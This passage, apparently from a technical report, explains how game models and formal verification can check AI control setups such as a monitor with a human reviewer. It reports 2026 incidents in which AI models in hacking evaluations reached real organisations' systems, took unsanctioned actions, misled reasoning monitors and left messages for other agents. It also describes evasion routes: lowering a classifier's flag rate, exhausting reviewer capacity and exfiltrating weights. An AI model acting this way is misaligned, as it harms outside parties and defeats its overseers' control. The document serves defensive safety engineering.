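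Intervals in the model also let the AI change its behavior without the check detecting it. If the model allows the classifier's flag rate to lie anywhere between 0.90 and 0.98, and the AI finds wording that lowers it to 0.90, the real system is still consistent with the model, so no fair bet can be expected to gain from the change. Operators should therefore calculate their guarantee from the lower end of the interval. If errors are independent, the chance of getting through twenty attacks unharmed is 12 percent at a rate of 0.90 and 36 percent at 0.95.

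Checking even a complete log can reveal a violation too late, because an AI can conform to the model for months and then once make a move the model omits. Trace checking would reject that run only after the harm had occurred, and a model monitor that needs 67 steps to detect a gradual change would be later still. Cirstea and colleagues suggest studying whether a trace checker could run alongside the program and block unsafe steps before they take effect. The engineer would have to add such a checker to the game as another safeguard, along with whatever the AI could do to get around it.

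## How can a verified model show what an evaluation has missed?

Trace checking finds a missing move only after the AI has used it. A game model can also help before a test begins, because it shows what must be true of the test environment and which situations the test should reach. The need for this became clear in 2026, when AI systems in supposedly isolated tests turned out to have internet access.

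### Isolated tests with an open connection

Developers measure how well their AI systems can hack by giving them *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the AI has to find a hidden piece of information, the flag, in a simulated network. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. It had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the exercises. It had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

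Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and Anthropic found them only while gathering material for an outside review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had an AI model read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further incidents of similar severity.

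Other Irregular customers had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's exercises because the fictional target's name happened to match a real domain. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reported that Meta had disclosed a similar incident, which Irregular called the "exact same evaluation-environment issue".

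Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all of its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in a single scenario. This doesn't quite fit Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents each came from a different scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular didn't give the total number of incidents. Irregular's chief executive said in November that the tests had run without their isolation controls configured, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

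The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had a different problem, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also disabled the filters that normally block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven AI models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in a single run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 across nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

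Irregular's customers relied on the false premise that the AI had no internet access. AISI knew about the access but didn't anticipate what the agents would do with it. In a game model, the first mistake is a missing AI action, and the second is an action with a missing outcome. The Hugging Face breach differed from both because OpenAI's models found their own way out of an environment that was meant to be sealed.

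Anthropic first explained the incidents by saying that its models had mistaken the real targets for part of the simulation. It withdrew this claim in September, after experiments suggested that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The guarantee in the small game doesn't depend on what the AI believes, so an engineer can correct the game model without settling what the AI models believed during the incidents.

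### Checking the assumptions before the run

An *environment assumption* is a premise about the world that a proof uses but does not prove. Writing these premises down gives the testers a list of things to check. For the small game, the list looks like this:

| Assumption | Check before the run | If it is false, can the operators still prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can act only by submitting proposals | From the AI's machine, try to reach an outside server that the testers own | no |
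| Submitting a proposal has no effect by itself | Submit a test proposal and leave it unreviewed | no |
| "Block" stops a proposal | Block a test proposal and see whether it runs anyway | no |
| The monitor always answers | Switch the monitor off and submit a proposal | only if the system waits for an answer |
| What runs is what the operators approved | Alter a test proposal after approval | yes, by approving nothing |
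| The AI can finish the task by harmless means | Have a person complete it using only permitted moves | yes |

The engineer fills in the last column by adding each failure to the game and rerunning the model checker. If the entry is "no", the test shouldn't start until somebody has confirmed the assumption.

The last assumption doesn't affect the guarantee against harm, but it affects what the AI is likely to try. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make AI models more likely to break the rules, although some agents broke them even when they had everything they needed.

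Anthropic says that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. This check also takes far less work than looking for misuse afterwards. According to Irregular, incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Even at a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, someone would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95 percent chance of finding one with an incident. In any run with the fault, the first test connection from the AI's machine should have succeeded, even if the AI never used the internet access itself.

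Assumptions need to be rechecked because they can become false later. Irregular normally checks that its fictional company names don't match real ones, but it missed the little-known domain in this case. It also points out that people constantly register new domains, so a name that was safe last month may not be safe today. It now wants to revalidate its exercises before each run. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, includes verifying containment before agents resume work after an incident.

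A fixed list of connection attempts covers only the routes that the testers thought of. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore also asks outside evaluators to have the AI under test look for a way out of the environment before the evaluation. The AI does this under close supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it finds a way out. This is a good way to find routes that no person had considered. But a hostile AI could find a route and not report it, so the AI's report that it found no route is weaker evidence than the testers' own connection attempts.

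Telling the AI that it has no internet access is not a check, so going online remains a possible move in the game. Anthropic now recommends giving an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making a claim that may be false. This removes a source of confusion for a cooperative AI, but for an untrusted one, the engineer should still model the connection as available unless something outside the AI blocks it. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, cautions against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the AI model.

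Testers should keep the results of these checks. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that every evaluation should leave a "receipt", so that a customer who learns of a fault months later can check whether it affected their runs. Anthropic had to work out from transcripts which runs had had internet access, and its first attempt missed some. With a record of one connection attempt per run, it could have looked this up.

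### Comparing what the AI can do in the model, the test and the deployment

An *affordance* is something the AI can do in the real system, whether or not the model lists it. A test environment and a deployment often have different affordances, so the engineer needs three lists. For the small game, they might look like this:

| Affordance | In the model? | In the test? | In the deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|
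| Submit a proposal | yes | yes | yes |
| Open a network connection | no | yes | no |
| Change a proposal after approval | yes | no | yes |
| Message the reviewer directly | no | no | yes |

The case of Irregular's customers involves a network connection. The proof doesn't cover what an AI can do with that connection, so the testers should either close it or add it to the model. If they add it as a move that can lead directly to harm, the guarantee fails for the same reason it does with "act directly".

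The clearest example of what an evaluation can miss is the AI changing a proposal after it has been approved. Suppose the testers replaced the program that executes proposals with a stand-in that only records them. The AI then cannot swap an approved proposal for another, so even a thousand clean runs provide no evidence of whether the real program would notice a swap. The engineer can see this gap from the table before running the test.

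The direct message to the reviewer is missing from both the model and the test. Perhaps the AI and the reviewer share a company chat system that nobody thought of as part of the deployment. Comparing the model with the test would not reveal this omission, so the engineer has to examine the deployment itself.

It is better to base these lists on what the surrounding system permits, such as which addresses the AI's machine can reach and which accounts it can use, than on the names of the AI's tools. A single tool that runs code can do thousands of things. Listing what the system permits is easier if it blocks everything that isn't on a short list. By default, Anthropic wants test environments to permit no outside connection except the one to the AI model itself. The US agencies also recommend strict lists of permitted connections, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway, according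 to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. With such a block, the engineer has two short lists to compare, but also has to check that the block works.

The entries also need enough detail to reveal a discrepancy. An engineer at AISI could have put "use the internet" on every list and found no discrepancy, since the access was intentional. The problem would have shown up only if downloading a tool and contacting a stranger were separate entries. If the model merges them into one action, the AI must be the player who chooses which result follows, as in a sound abstraction.

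AISI also found that one agent had left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and that later agents found and reused what it had left behind. A model that treats each run as a separate game omits this side channel between runs. The channel also undermines the statistical bound for clean runs, which requires the runs to be independent.

The defenders' moves need the same comparison. Both AISI and Anthropic tested AI models without the filters that protect the released versions, so the defenders in the test were weaker than those in normal use. An attack that succeeds in such a test may fail in the deployment. Anthropic later concluded that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it had analysed in depth. It is more dangerous to operators when the test includes a safeguard that the deployment lacks, because a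 clean result may be due to that safeguard.

### Turning a winning strategy into a test

When a guarantee fails, the model checker can usually produce a winning strategy for the AI, which can serve as a test script. Suppose the reviewer in the small game has time to review only two flagged proposals per shift, and the software automatically allows any others so that work doesn't pile up. The engineer adds a counter for the reviews left and checks again whether the monitor and the human can prevent harm.

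They can't. When no reviews are left, a harmful proposal takes effect whether the monitor passes it or flags it, so the checker removes that state in its first pass. It works backwards from there and removes the start of the shift in the eighth. In a turn-based game, the number of the pass is also the number of steps within which the AI can force harm, and the eight steps are easy to follow:

| Attempt | AI | Monitor | Human | Result |
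|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proposes something harmful | flags it | blocks it | one review left |
| 2 | proposes something harmful | flags it | blocks it | no reviews left |
| 3 | proposes something harmful | flags or passes it | has no turn | harm |

The testers can run this sequence on the real system with a harmless substitute, such as a proposal to create an empty file that the rules forbid. If the file appears on the third attempt, the real system has the flaw. The operators might then change the software so that it holds further flags until the next shift. With this change, the checker finds that the guarantee holds again, although the AI can still delay work by making harmful proposals.

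If the file doesn't appear, the real system may have a safeguard that the model leaves out, or the model may contain a move that the AI doesn't have. The testers may also have been lucky, for instance because a second reviewer happened to be on duty. They should find out which explanation is right before they correct the model.

An ordinary evaluation could easily miss this flaw. If an AI submits 20 proposals per shift and one in a hundred is harmful, three harmful proposals fall in the same shift only about once in a thousand shifts. A script from the model checker produces three in the first shift, much as a single game by a competent player exposed the error in Beacon.

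A model that passes verification contains no winning strategy for the AI, but an engineer can still use it to find tests by making one environment assumption false at a time and collecting the winning strategies that appear. For example, if "block" doesn't stop proposals, the AI wins just by making a harmful one. The test is to block a harmful proposal and see whether it still runs. Each "no" in the table of assumptions yields a test in this way.

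Scripts of this kind test the safeguards, since the testers decide what the AI does. To learn what the AI would choose by itself, they can bring it to a critical point, such as when no reviews are left, and let it continue from there many times. Anthropic did something similar with its transcripts. In one, a model had stopped attacking after concluding that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so its good behaviour in the original run had apparently been luck.

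Anthropic has also rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour outside a simulation. It acknowledges that its earlier tests never included an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

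### Measuring what the test runs reached

A game model can help find such untested combinations if the engineer has included the relevant conditions. Three conditions would have been enough here: whether the internet is reachable, whether the prompt describes the environment correctly, and whether the task has a permitted solution. Each can be true or false, so there are eight combinations. Listing them with the number of test runs for each would have shown which ones were untested.

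The same method works for the states of the small game. Suppose the testers log 1,000 rounds, and a later audit establishes which proposals were harmful. The AI made 990 benign proposals, all of which the monitor passed, and 10 harmful ones, all of which the monitor flagged and the human blocked. The runs reached five of the seven states. The two they never reached were harm, which is the outcome to avoid, and "flagged benign".

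That missing state matters because the reviewer sees only the flag. "Flagged benign" and "flagged harmful" therefore belong to the same *information set*, one group in the reviewer's information partition, and the test covered only half of it:

| Player | What the player sees | Possible state | Times reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| monitor | a benign proposal | benign proposal | 990 |
| monitor | a harmful proposal | harmful proposal | 10 |
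| human | a flag | flagged harmful | 10 |
| human | a flag | flagged benign | 0 |

In the test, the reviewer blocked all ten flagged proposals and was right each time. In deployment, the monitor may also raise false alarms, and after 200 of them the reviewer may have got into the habit of clicking "allow". The test provides no evidence about this because it included no false alarms.

An evaluation that reaches every state must also test whether the monitor can tell harmful proposals from benign ones. If all the benign proposals in the test were edits to text files, and all the harmful ones were obvious attempts to delete a database, even a very crude monitor would classify them all correctly. The testers need harmful proposals that look like ordinary edits, and benign ones that look alarming.

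Evaluations should also include harmful proposals that come with a convincing explanation. Anthropic tested monitors that read an AI model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated and no real harm was taking place. In the small game, this corresponds to the monitor putting a harmful proposal in the wrong information set because of something the AI wrote.

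The model checker can help testers decide what to test first. The engineer changes the result of one move at a time to "harm" and checks the guarantee again. The small game has nine moves that don't already begin or end in harm. Changing the result of any one of these four breaks the guarantee: submitting a benign proposal, submitting a harmful one, flagging a harmful one, and blocking a harmful one that the monitor has flagged. For the other five, the operators have another way to prevent harm. In the log of 1,000 rounds, three of the four critical moves occurred only ten times each, so the next tests should concentrate on those three.

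Coverage measures only how much of the engineer's model a test has reached, so it doesn't account for anything the engineer left out. If the game omits the reviewer's limit of two flags per shift, it has no state for "no reviews left", and a test can reach 100 percent coverage without ever using up the reviewer's two reviews.

### Properties that hold because nothing happened

A property can be true because the threat it concerns never arises. Engineers call this *vacuity*. Consider the rule that the monitor flags every harmful proposal in the next step:

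G(harmful proposal → next flagged)

If the engineer forgot to give the AI the move "propose harmful", this formula is true even for a monitor that passes everything. The usual check is to replace the part after the arrow with something that is always false. If the formula is still true, the model contains no harmful proposals and the original result is worthless.

For claims about ability, the engineer can check two further formulas. The first, ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F harmful proposal, means that the AI can make a harmful proposal, and it should be true. The second, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬harm, means that harm never occurs whatever the players do, and it should be false in the full game. If it is true there, the guarantee for the monitor and the human would hold even if they did nothing to prevent harm, so it is not evidence of how good the safeguards are. After the engineer has deleted the moves that the operators promise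 never to make, the second formula should be true, so only the first is a useful check.

Mistakes of this kind are common enough to be worth looking for. Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (1997) reported in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* that, in their experience with computer hardware, about 20 percent of formulas typically passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new design. These passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment. The PocketFlow specification that restricted tool calls for an agent with no tool calls had the same flaw.

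Test results can be vacuous too. No harm occurred in the log of 1,000 rounds, so the bound for clean runs limits the rate of harm to 0.3 percent per round for an AI that behaves like the one in the test. But the monitor faced only ten harmful proposals, so the same formula limits the share of such proposals it would miss only to 30 percent. For an AI that attacks in every round, only the 30 percent bound applies. Reports of adversarial evaluations should therefore state how often the threat arose as well as how many runs ended without harm.

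A large number of clean runs can be misleading, as the isolation failures of 2026 show. Irregular says that the AI models stayed inside the simulated network in the vast majority of runs. Those runs were not evidence of isolation, because the models could have left the network.

### Evidence from ordinary software

A model needs a lot of detail in the right places to reveal omissions, but detail makes model checking slow. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (Ouyang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in ZooKeeper, a widely used program that helps distributed systems coordinate their work. A detailed model of the whole program had too many states to check, while a simple one left gaps between the model and the code.

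They wrote TLA+ specifications of the program's modules at several levels of detail. To examine a change to one module, they combined a detailed specification of that module with simple specifications of the others, while preserving the interactions between modules. They also checked that the model conformed to the code. In this way they found six severe bugs, which violated five types of required properties. They then verified the repairs, which ZooKeeper's developers adopted.

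An engineer could divide the small game in the same way. To prepare a test of the reviewer, they would model the queue of flags and the length of a shift in detail but leave the network as a single assumption. To prepare a test of isolation, they would do the reverse. The ZooKeeper study is good evidence that this division is practical for a large, changing program, but weaker evidence for AI deployments, because nothing in ZooKeeper was looking for a way around the model. An AI may combine weaknesses in different modules, and a model that details only one module at a time could miss the combination.

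No published study appears to have measured whether a verified strategic model improves an evaluation of an AI system. Researchers could test this by planting known flaws in a copy of a deployment and giving the model to only half of the testers. They would need to plant some flaws that the model represents and some that it doesn't. Testers can use the model to choose tests only for what it represents, so those who have it may well find more of the flaws it represents and, if they spend all their time on those tests, fewer of the others.

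## Can the gap between model and world be closed?

Checking assumptions, comparing affordances and reading logs all make a game model more accurate, but none of them shows when the model is complete. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) argues that for most real systems, nobody can certify that the model is complete. The paper is about AI agents that produce software, but its argument applies to any proof about a system in use.

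### Three gaps

In one example from their own work, an AI system had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. Its version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test. It did this by saving only the seed from which the benchmark generated its values and recomputing the values when asked, so it would have lost a real customer's data.

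Krentsel and colleagues describe such failures with six letters. A developer or an AI agent revises a program P until an evaluator E, such as a test suite or a proof checker, accepts it. E judges P by the written requirements R and a model M of the environment. The people responsible care about something else, namely whether P does what they intend, I, in the real world, W. Three things can go wrong:

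- The *requirement gap* is the difference between R and I. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever its clients give it.
- The *model gap* is the difference between M and W. The benchmark's values were predictable, while real ones are arbitrary.
- The *evaluation gap* exists when E accepts P although P violates R in some run that M allows.

Closing one gap doesn't close the others. More realistic test values would have made the store fail its tests, but the requirement would still have been missing.

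In the small game, R is the formula, M is the game, and P is the strategy of the monitor and the human:

| Gap | Example in the small game | Can a proof close it? |
|---|---|---|
| requirement gap | the operators want work to get done, but the formula G¬harm also accepts a monitor and a human who block everything | no |
| model gap | the real AI can act without making a proposal | no |
| evaluation gap | testers try only benign proposals and accept a monitor that passes everything | yes |

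If the proof checker works, a proof closes the evaluation gap, because it covers every run that M allows, whereas tests cover only a sample. But the proof takes R and M as premises, so it can't show that they are the right ones. Krentsel and colleagues write that a sound proof from a wrong premise "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively".

### Why nobody can certify that a model is complete

To certify that the model gap is closed, an engineer would have to show that M represents every condition in the world that could affect whether the system does what people want. Krentsel and colleagues review the ways an engineer could try to show this.

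Reasoning inside the model can't show whether the gap is closed, because the gap consists of what the model leaves out. Galimullin and colleagues' result on missing actions is a precise example, since no ordinary ATL formula can reveal what an absent action would do. The engineer can add detail, but then has to ask whether the larger model also leaves something out.

Testing in the real world avoids the model, but there are too many conditions to test them all. Some, such as a large outage or an actual break-in, are too slow, expensive or dangerous to try, and others don't exist yet at the time of the test. A complete formal description of the world would avoid this problem if anyone could write one, but it would be another model, and a proof would cover only what that model includes.

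Software, hardware, attackers and the people who work with the system also keep changing. A game model that was right in March can be wrong in April because somebody added the AI's account to the company chat.

According to Krentsel and colleagues, Smith (1985) had already argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that correctness within a model can't establish that the model represents the world adequately. They also cite the *qualification problem*, the difficulty of stating every condition under which an action has its intended result, which they trace to McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*. McCarthy illustrated it with a puzzle about taking missionaries and cannibals across a river by boat, where someone can always object that the boat may leak or that there may be a bridge. A game model that left these out would be missing an outcome (the leak) and an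 action (using the bridge).

This argument is informal, but its main step is hard to dispute. It shows only that nobody can prove a model includes everything that matters, though a model may in fact do so. It doesn't establish how large the gap is, which could be tiny for a machine with a single cable and enormous for an agent with a web browser. It also gives no reason to prefer testing to proof, because a test environment is a model of the deployment too.

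### Which parts of a deployment could be an exception?

Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception when both the intent and the relevant world have fixed limits. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. It only has to output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, under the fixed rules of Boolean logic. The model can include all 65,536 pairs, and both gaps can then be certified closed for this one property.

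The certificate covers the adder as a logical design. Covering its speed, power use, heat tolerance or behaviour when a part fails requires extending R and M, and each extension can bring new gaps. The adder is an exception because the rules of Boolean logic are, by agreement, the whole of the relevant world. Checking a mathematical proof is similar, although the requirement gap returns if someone translates the conjecture into the wrong formula.

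Some parts of an AI deployment come close to this:

| Part | Property that an engineer can state exactly | What a proof of it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| code that permits or refuses tool calls | no call goes ahead without an unused approval | whether the approval was wise |
| parser | every output is one of the listed actions | whether the AI's text meant that action |
| firewall rules | no rule forwards traffic from the AI's machine to an outside address | other cables, and faults in the firewall |
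| proof checker | it accepts only valid proofs | whether the theorem is the one the operators need |
| monitor that judges whether a proposal is harmful | none, because "harmful" has no exact definition | – |
| human reviewer | none | – |

The parts that qualify are deterministic programs with a fixed interface. Containment verification of an agent framework is a proof about such parts. The claim that the monitor and the human can prevent harm in the deployment doesn't qualify, because it depends on every row of the table and on any rows that nobody thought to add.

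Operators can rely more on the parts that qualify. For instance, they could replace a monitor that judges whether an email is harmful with a rule that allows emails only to listed addresses. The drawback is that the AI could then no longer email a new customer.

### Can strong guarantees reach the physical world?

People have disagreed for several years about whether such proofs are worth the effort. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), proposes combining a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. Sceptics doubt that this approach can produce strong guarantees about anything outside a computer.

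One of them is Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing programs with randomised inputs. He gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, speaking for himself and not for his employer. He likes formal verification and wants it as part of a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers overstate what it can do.

He first objects that nobody can reason formally about the inside of a modern AI model, because even a small one has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. This is a strong objection to proving that an AI is well behaved, but it has little force against a game model, which lets the AI choose any of its moves and so doesn't require a theory of how it chooses.

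His objection to world models does apply to games. He argues that a world model moves the problem to showing that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time on direct *threat modelling*, listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

This objection is strongest when the harm occurs in a system that the operators don't control. For example, an AI allowed to query databases on the internet could trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server through a series of ordinary-looking queries. To prove that this never happens, an engineer would need a model of the server, including the bug. Ruling out harm to people is harder still, because the model would have to include bodies, minds and institutions. Similarly, proving that a Mars lander's software is free of certain programming errors doesn't guarantee that the lander will reach the ground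 intact.

Defenders of formal methods have three main replies.

#### Designing systems to be verifiable

Engineers don't need to be able to verify every possible system, because they can design one whose important properties are easy to prove. Machines that synthesise DNA are a disputed case. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro, which he reads as requiring these machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Biologists are nowhere near having the knowledge this would require.

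Defenders say the proposal is much narrower. A machine would make only sequences that carry a digital signature from an approved body. The proofs would cover the signature check and the hardware that erases its secret keys if somebody tampers with it.

This is a good answer. It replaces an open-ended task with one like the adder, since a machine can check a signature exactly. The resulting proof is useful, but it covers only the claim that unsigned sequences don't get made. The approved body still has to judge whether a signed sequence is harmless, and somebody has to make sure that the machine in the laboratory matches the design in the proof.

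The approach also sacrifices some usefulness. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes conventional software wherever it works, but doesn't expect it to outperform machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. People will therefore keep using systems that nobody designed to be verifiable, and will need other ways to deal with the risks of those systems.

#### Guarantees from an inaccurate model

The second reply is that a guarantee doesn't require a fully accurate model. Given an assumption about which problems are hard to compute, a proof in cryptography typically covers every attacker with limited computing power, so it doesn't have to predict what an attacker will do.

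Operators can use the same idea against an untrusted AI. Suppose its weights, the numbers that define the model, take up 1,000 gigabytes, and a verified network device lets no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave the data centre. Copying the weights out through that device would take the AI at least 100 days, whatever its goals or abilities.

This calculation assumes that the AI cannot compress the weights. If it found a way to shrink them to a tenth of their size, it would need only ten days. The calculation also assumes that all outgoing traffic passes through the device, but several AI developers learned in 2026 that tests they believed to be isolated had an open connection.

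This reply refutes the claim that guarantees need a complete physics of the world, but not Krentsel and colleagues' conclusion. A model that gives the AI more freedom than it has can replace thousands of uncertain details with a few premises that a person can inspect. But if the model lets the AI do anything conceivable, including acting without the operators' safeguards, no guarantee can be proved.

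#### Watching for departures from the model

The third reply is that operators can watch for signs that the model is wrong and, if any appear, switch the AI to a safe mode. Krentsel and colleagues similarly recommend a runtime monitor for each important requirement and assumption that can be observed, because an assumption may fail before the system visibly does anything wrong. But they warn that monitors based on a flawed model may have the same omissions, so people should review the monitors and add independent measurements.

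Like trace checking, this helps only if the departure appears in the operators' records before the harm occurs. A gradual fall in the classifier's accuracy may appear in time, but a single action that bypasses the monitor may not.

#### What bridges can and can't show

Defenders also appeal to ordinary engineering. Models of bridges are approximate, but engineers know the range in which the models are valid, and the bridges they build seldom collapse. This is good evidence that an imperfect model can justify a great deal of confidence.

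Sceptics reply that design rules work for people who want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and put the weak point where the rules don't apply. This matters more for untrusted AI than for almost any other technology, because the operators have to plan for an AI that looks for such weak points. Defenders largely agree, and say this is why safety needs proofs that cover every adversary in a stated class. But someone has to define the class, and if the real AI has an ability outside it, the proofs don't cover that AI and there is still a gap between model and world.

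Hatfield-Dodds's preference for direct threat modelling is reasonable when the main uncertainty is about the world, because a model checker cannot establish physical facts such as whether a cable is plugged in. Formal work is worth the effort when the danger comes from combinations of known parts, which people are bad at working through by hand. For example, model checking found an election bug in Microsoft's ledger software. A game model is also a written threat model, so much of the work of building it would be necessary anyway.

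### Where formal verification stands among priorities

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives the best available picture of how the field ranks this work. It draws on consultations with more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Fourteen people at a workshop refined the most promising projects and scored their importance, and seven others estimated the effort each would take.

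"Establish formal verification of security properties" ranked ninth for importance. The item was originally worded more specifically, as provable assurances that an unaligned AI can't take particular actions, such as copying itself out. It scored 35.20, compared with 46.89 for the top item, a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage of AI systems. Ratings from 1 to 5 counted as −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so the average depends mostly on how many experts gave the highest rating, and a score of 35.20 corresponds to about three in ten doing so.

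The project did much worse on cost-effectiveness, which Gekker and colleagues define as

importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| public collection of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| threat modelling of AI as an attacker on its own infrastructure | 29.13 | 0.65 |
| permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| formal verification of security properties | 35.20 | 0.03 |
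| confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is using it | 42.73 | 0.02 |

These figures appear to support Hatfield-Dodds, since threat modelling scores more than 20 times as high as formal verification on cost-effectiveness and only somewhat lower on importance. But permission frameworks and confidential computing score as low on cost-effectiveness as formal verification, although the experts considered both more important. The formula gives a low score to projects that are difficult or that many groups are already working on. It also divides the credit equally among all efforts, so it favours small, neglected projects over large ones that need many contributors. A low score is a reason to expect slow progress from one more project, but only weak evidence that the field should do without the work.

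The numbers are also uncertain, because they are based on small groups recruited largely through professional networks and the researchers could count only publicly visible efforts. Some of the authors disclose a commercial interest in the results. One co-founded a company whose products closely match several recommendations, including the one on formal verification.

The agenda's case for formal verification rests partly on proofs becoming easier to produce. They used to take scarce specialists a lot of work, and AI systems that write code may make them practical for many more components. Krentsel and colleagues also expect implementation to become easy, but they think human judgement about requirements and realistic evaluation will then be the bottlenecks. They point out that AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, where a proof checker can judge results almost perfectly, and that no comparable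 check exists for an open environment. The PocketFlow experiment fits this view because its weak point was a specification, not a proof.

Gekker and colleagues write that formal verification guarantees security properties "under all possible conditions", but the guarantee covers only the conditions in the model. Most of the projects they suggest are more modest, such as limits on how much data a machine can upload, network settings that provably prevent one agent from communicating with another, and logs that are provably complete. These are mostly properties of conventional software that an engineer can state exactly. A provably complete log would be especially useful for trace checking, although the engineer would still have to decide which events it should contain.
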